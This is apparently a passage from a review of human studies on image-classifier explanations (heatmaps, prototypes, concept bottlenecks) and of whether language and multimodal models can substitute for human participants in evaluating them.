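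- ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares regions of a photograph with prototypes, which are small patches from its training images.
- ProtoTree, which also uses prototypes but arranges them in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and picked the class they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. With Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also picked the class they thought the classifier had predicted.

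These are the results for birds:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the prediction when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct class, classifier right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct class, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
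| Picked the classifier's answer, classifier right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Picked the classifier's answer, classifier wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

Across six studies, including two further ones on ImageNet photographs, people found an average of 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the studies had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Participants may have assumed that an AI is usually right, so the 60% doesn't show that the explanations made them more trusting. The comparison with right predictions is more informative. Participants believed an average of 71% of those, so the explanations helped them tell right from wrong, but only a little.

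People also picked the correct class only 40% of the time on average, where guessing gives 25%. This average combines very different cases. With Grad-CAM on birds, people picked the correct class 71% of the time when the classifier was right and 26% when it was wrong.

The second score does not necessarily mean the heatmaps are faulty. When a classifier is wrong, a faithful explanation should make the wrong class look well supported. Grad-CAM seems to have done this to some extent, since people identified the classifier's wrong answer 54% of the time on the same kind of photograph. They had learned something about the classifier that did not help them identify the bird correctly.

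BagNet's heatmaps exactly determine its prediction, which is always the class whose heatmap has the highest total. People therefore only had to find the reddest of four maps, but they managed this about half the time when the classifier was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suspect that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

### Do prototypes resemble what they match?

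A prototype explanation only makes sense to people who can see the resemblance it relies on, such as the one between a bird's wing and the patch of a training photograph that ProtoPNet matches it to. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of such matches. The ratings were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06) and not significantly related to ProtoPNet's.

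In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) raise several objections to these experiments. People may interpret the points on a rating scale differently. The rectangles drawn around the matched regions often include areas the classifier ignored. The experiments also sorted ProtoPNet's prototypes by class and hid their activation values, although the classifier uses both the values and the full set of prototypes to decide.

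Their own experiments settle the first two objections, mostly in favour of the original finding. They replaced the ratings with a simpler choice, in which participants saw two matches and said whether the first, the second, both or neither was good. They also replaced the rectangles with outlines of the most active area. Even so, people accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches and 35% of ProtoTree's. TesNet, the best of the six prototype classifiers they tested, reached 43%.

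In a separate test, participants accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes and 90% of ProtoTree's as showing a relevant part of the subject. So people can recognise what a prototype shows and still not see it in the new photograph. Davoodi and colleagues explain that the classifier only needs a photograph of a fox to be closer to the fox prototype than to the wolf prototype, even if it isn't very close to either. They trained one TesNet with a single prototype for each of seven kinds of animal, and it was about 88% accurate even though the images it matched looked very different from each other.

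The objection about hidden values is stronger, because Kim and colleagues tested simplified versions of both classifiers. With ProtoTree, for example, participants made only the last two decisions in a tree that can require ten. But it is hard to show the values without giving away the answer. Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with a number for its class and a confidence level, and asked which class the classifier had chosen. People were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and at least 85% of the time for three of the other four classifiers.

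A participant could predict the classifier's decision without looking at any pictures, by finding the class number that appears most often with high confidence. The researchers also kept only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the classifier's decision. Only ProtoPool had a low score (49%), and it listed three classes for each prototype, which makes counting harder. Testing a group that saw only the numbers would show how much the pictures contribute.

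### Correcting the concepts

Concept bottleneck models let people act on errors they notice. A user who sees that the model has missed the striped chest can switch that concept on and get a new answer. When Koh and colleagues introduced these models, they simulated such corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, and accuracy rose. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections.

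In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that was right on seven of the ten. In another, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves from pictures of the cards. The model was 99% accurate for half of the players and 81% accurate for the rest, because the second version was trained on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens. Some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw concepts such as the total value of their hand, and some could change the concepts with sliders.

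Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, as did 23 of the 52 players who had them. These users were reasonably good at finding mistakes. In both the skin study and the games with the less accurate blackjack model, their changes mostly left the concepts at least as accurate as before. As the games went on, players changed correct concepts less often but kept changing incorrect ones. With the accurate blackjack model there was little to correct, and people mainly moved the sliders to see what would happen.

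Better concepts mostly did not improve the model's answers, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 altered the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the model give weight to different concepts. In the invented bird classifier, for example, red crown adds the same amount to the scores for "woodpecker" and "redpoll", so correcting it cannot change which scores higher. People may also have corrected too few concepts. In the photographs where doctors made changes, they changed an average of 2.5 of the skin model's 22 concepts.

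Players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the suggestion (91% against 85% with the accurate model, and 81% against 78% with the less accurate one). The combined difference is barely significant (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test), and the paper reports many such tests. Using the sliders made no significant difference. The doctors were right 78% of the time, but they all worked with the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped them.

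Bogani and colleagues included the missing comparison. In their first study, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were genuine or fraudulent. The model was right about eight of the ten, and its concepts were properties such as "time pressure" and "reply request":

| Help from the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Predicted label | 81% |
| Label and concepts | 83% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% |

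Overall, people shown concepts were not significantly more accurate than people shown only the label. All three groups with help did only slightly better than the model by itself (80%). On the emails that the model got wrong, however, people were right 68% of the time with fixed concepts and 55% with only the label (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests). The concepts don't seem to have made people reject more good advice, because the overall figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right. This is one of the few results in which named concepts helped people notice errors, although the concepts described emails instead of images.

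The second study used photographs of two sparrow species, with concepts such as "striped chest" that are easier to check by eye. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively change them. The first condition is consistent with Li's results for seagulls and cancer cells. The third is harder to establish because participants chose whether to change any concepts, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

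One reason for such modest gains may be that the person and the AI often rely on the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this idea mathematically. In its model, a perfectly rational person would never do worse with the AI than alone. But someone who sees a striped chest, and then counts the AI's "striped chest" as a second piece of evidence, becomes too confident, and a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

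### Trust and preference beside performance

Explanations often increase people's trust in a classifier without improving what they can do, as happened with the simple heatmaps that Li's group tested. Li thinks people like attractive pictures and pay little attention to whether they are faithful.

A medical imaging study found a similar pattern for noticing errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants checked whether software had correctly aligned 3D scans with 2D images. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and helpful when it came with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 55% without help to 68% with the AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was 76% accurate, and participants often missed its errors.

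Some researchers infer trust from how often people agree with the model rather than from questionnaires. Furby and colleagues found that when doctors left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the skin model on 82% of photographs, although the model was right on only 70% of all the photographs. The researchers interpret this as too much trust. When doctors changed concepts, they agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that using the sliders brought trust into line with the model's accuracy.

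Both readings are doubtful. Doctors presumably used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model, so agreement on those photographs would be lower even if the sliders had no effect on trust. Agreement on the other photographs may have been high partly because they were easy, and a doctor and a model would reach the same diagnosis independently.

Preferences are also a poor guide. Of the 20 Merlin users, 14 liked prototypes best. Most also liked lists of concepts, but some wanted proper birding terms instead of "long beak" or "white body". One asked whether 1.7 was a good score, and four found the format overwhelming. Ten complained that the heatmaps were too coarse, often because they highlighted the whole bird.

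But the Merlin users were judging mock-ups, and in the experiments with working prototype-based classifiers, people rejected more than half of the matches. One Merlin user said that matches between parts that don't look alike would make them more sceptical of the app, so the favourite format might have been less popular if it had shown real explanations. Another worried that a convincing explanation for a wrong answer would mislead people who are trying to learn. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a later study with 24 participants, found that interactive versions of heatmaps, concepts and prototypes gave people more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, but also created new difficulties.

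People also value explanations enough to give up accuracy for them. Kim and colleagues asked their 950 crowd workers how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they chose it over the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. A user might reasonably accept lower accuracy to check a classifier's reasoning, but these participants had believed most of the classifier's wrong predictions.

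## Can AI models stand in for the human participants?

Experiments with people are slow, and each additional explanation method adds to the cost because it usually needs its own group of participants. The husky, leaf and fox tests took 1,150 recruits to compare six kinds of saliency map. The human experiments in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units from nine networks, a tiny fraction of the units in those networks. An AI model can answer thousands of questions for a few dollars, and it can answer each one without any memory of the others.

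Researchers have tried using AI models to label features or to judge how easily people would recognise them. They have also shown models an explanation and had them predict the classifier's output.

### Labelling features

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows how the first job works. One model takes the images that activate a neuron and writes a label, such as "concept related to lamps". A segmentation program then uses that label to mark the areas it identifies as lamps in the images. A closer match between the marked areas and the neuron's real activations indicates a better label.

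The right answers come from the activations, so the model doesn't have to reach a label the way a person would. In the branch and water test by Chiaburu and colleagues, the language model described the features and predicted their activations better than the human participants did, although it read captions instead of seeing the photographs. But that comparison covers only two features.

Even an accurate label, such as "ground beetle", can still be useless to a reader who doesn't know the term.

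### Scoring features without people

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated a task that earlier studies had given to people. A participant sees some images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it strongly. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

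The automatic version replaces her with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how alike two images look to people. It gives each new image a score:

score = average similarity to the strong images − average similarity to the weak images

The difference between the two images' scores then gives the probability of choosing correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference / 0.16))

Suppose the feature is "red crown". A new photograph of a woodpecker has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.2 to the weak ones, so it scores 0.4. A photograph of a bus has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35, so it scores −0.1. The difference is 0.5, which gives a probability of 96%. The feature's overall result is the average over 20 such pairs. (The published formula multiplies by 0.16, but with similarities between −1 and 1 that could never give more than about 0.66, and the paper reports results of 0.99. The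 constant presumably divides.)

The automatic results had a correlation of 0.80 with human results across the 767 units that people had already tested. About 30 people had judged each unit, and the noise in their answers would have limited even a perfect measure to a correlation of about 0.82. For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions before collecting any human answers. They picked the 42 untested units with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and tested 236 people. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring units harder. This is a much better check than most substitutes have had. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units.

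However, the automatic measure inherits any flaw in the human task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that people can do the task partly by elimination. They replaced the strong images with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal little about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because people could still rule out an image that looked like the weak examples. DreamSim can succeed in the same way, because its score subtracts the similarity to the weak images.

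In the original human study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines of 60% and 53.6%, which leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. As a share of that room, the two networks' gains are nearly equal, since (83 − 60)/40 and (80 − 53.6)/46.4 are both about 0.57.

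In their 2026 study, people clicked on the place in a new image where they thought the feature was active, instead of choosing between two images, so they could not answer by elimination. The study covered about 6,000 features from six networks. Roughly 440 recruits received $2.95 each, about $1,300 in total, so better design can make human studies cheaper too. The saving came from testing many features a few times each, which gives a stable average for a network but little information about any single feature.

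The study also shows that it matters which human response an AI model imitates. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, but DINOv2 came last of the six networks when they had to click on the right place. An AI model that accurately reproduced people's confidence would have favoured the wrong network.

### Replacing the person who reads the explanation

The second job is harder to check. *ConSim* gives a language model much the same test that people took with huskies and foxes, but all of its classifiers work on text. One of them reads a short biography and chooses among ten occupations. The test has three steps:

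1. The language model reads a description of the task and the names of the classes. In some versions it also reads which concepts matter for each class. Each concept appears as the five words that activate it most, with its importance written as "−−", "−", "+" or "++".
2. It usually sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts.

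The score is the share of outputs that the language model predicts correctly. Two baselines leave out the explanations, one with the 20 examples and one without. A third treats each neuron as a concept, to test whether extracting concepts helps. The researchers also repeated the test with anonymous class names, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the language model could not simply recognise a surgeon's biography.

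The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, methods and prompts for about $7. Scores on different datasets aren't comparable, so they compared two methods only under identical conditions and ranked the methods by how many of these comparisons they won. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique CRAFT uses for images, came first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second, followed by single neurons and then no explanation. Two other standard ways of compressing data did worse than no explanation. Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking.

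Lists of words also did better than short names. But each concept's name was the closest match from a list that another language model had written for the task, so some names may have fitted badly.

The researchers didn't compare the ranking with one from people, and they acknowledge that there is no proof the two would match. For support they cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated an earlier human study with seven language models. People in the earlier study had judged explanations from an app that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical is safe. The best models reproduced six of the nine statistical findings. They did well on predicting the app's output and badly on how confident people felt. The 2024 study used no images and left saliency maps to future work.

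Applying the *ConSim* ranking to image classifiers therefore takes two untested steps, from language models to people and from text to images.

### When the simulator solves the task itself

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* repeated the experiment with six datasets and four newer language models. Antonin Poché is the first author of both papers. The methods ranked in roughly the same order, but the language models appeared to be classifying the texts on their own and making little use of the explanations, like the birdwatcher in the previous section who "predicted" a classifier's output by naming the bird.

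A baseline that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true class would score only 50%. To reach 70%, the language model must also match 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

It can do this without any information about the classifier if the same texts mislead both. For example, both may label a surgeon's biography "physician" if it reads like a physician's.

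Several other results suggest the same shortcut:

- Whether the prompt contained explanations, only examples or neither, the predictions agreed on 77% to 90% of texts.
- With three of the four language models, concepts raised scores by only one to three points. With the fourth, they lowered them.
- On film reviews, the language models mostly gave the review's true sentiment and matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time.
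- For the class "dentist", one method's main concept was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and another's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor". On the three medical occupations that included it, both methods scored 71.2%.

Telling the language model to imitate the classifier, even where the two disagreed, generally lowered scores. The paper does not conclude that the explanations went unused. They helped more on a dataset with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". The language models were also small and did no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model could use explanations better, but it would also know more about the task, so the shortcut might not disappear.

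Anonymizing the classes prevents this shortcut but allows another, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing that Class_0 means "surgeon". To show this, the researchers tested an explanation whose concepts are simply the class names, which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. It scored no better than no explanation when the classes had their real names, but when they were anonymous it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real method, a sparse autoencoder. Revealing the class names could therefore account for the autoencoder's whole gain of about 11.6 points, although this doesn't prove that it did.

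The paper recommends that researchers test on more of the classifier's mistakes, add an explanation that only leaks the class names, and choose unfamiliar or difficult tasks. It also recommends using several language models and enough repetitions, and reporting the size of any differences as well as their significance.

These controls would matter at least as much for images, because an AI model that recognises birds could take the same shortcut with a bird classifier.

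### Do AI models rank explanations as people do?

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, made the broadest comparison with people so far. They gave 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, adapted versions of five human studies. They then compared the models' ranking of the explanations with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

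| Purpose of the explanation | Compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people to estimate blood alcohol | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide when to rely on an AI | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Persuading people to watch a recommended film | 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Helping health workers improve a classifier | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Advising rejected loan applicants | 200 plans | 0.51 |

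(The loan study measured whether willingness to follow a plan falls as its cost rises.)

The overall average of 0.65 is well above zero but less precise than it looks, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those score 0.5 or more. Kenny and colleagues also treat the human order as certain. In the alcohol study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in the three conditions, so close that another group's scores might have produced a different order.

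According to the paper, an AI whose scores are wrong can still rank explanations correctly if its errors differ by less than the gap between the explanations' human scores. Suppose people predict a classifier 70% of the time with heatmap A and 60% with heatmap B, while the AI scores 90% and 84%. The AI's scores are 20 and 24 points too high, but those errors differ by only 4 points and the human scores differ by 10, so A still comes first. If people had scored 70% and 67%, the same errors would give 90% and 91%, and B would come first. Many gaps in the image experiments are this small. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, for example, the longest concept list led the example photographs by 3.6 points.

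The reliance study was also run with a second set of materials, biographies like those in *ConSim*, but the models did so well unaided that explanations could barely improve their performance. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results and advise caution with text classification. None of the five studies tested saliency maps on an image classifier, and the models received feature importances as written numbers. The researchers present their method as a complement to user testing, not a replacement.

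Vision studies also give reasons for caution. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), people's accuracy on partly masked images clearly ranked three explanation methods, but an emotion classifier's accuracy on the same images did not. That classifier was far more limited than today's multimodal models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared leading multimodal models with 673 people who described how they perceived short videos. The models agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

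### A reader with unlimited patience

Even when a model really uses an explanation, a person might not be able to. A typical *ConSim* prompt is about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), and the language model processes all of it before every answer. A crowd worker might skim it, and participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study overlooked many concepts on far shorter lists. One concept in the published prompt consists of the words "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london", which would mean little to most people.

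A model's failure is also weak evidence that people would fail. The language models that kept giving the true sentiment of film reviews may have ignored a pattern that a person would have looked for, knowing that the classifier makes mistakes.

Substitutes are more useful for deciding what to test on people. A model can compare the accuracy of thousands of labels, and a leakage baseline can detect explanations that only reveal the answer. Researchers can then recruit people for the remaining comparisons, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with their easiest and hardest units.

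The husky, leaf and fox tests would be a good way to try out a multimodal model as a substitute for human participants, because the human results already exist. A good substitute would benefit from the same maps on the same tasks as people did. Researchers would need new photographs and a different planted rule, since the model's training data may include the finding that husky classifiers rely on snow.
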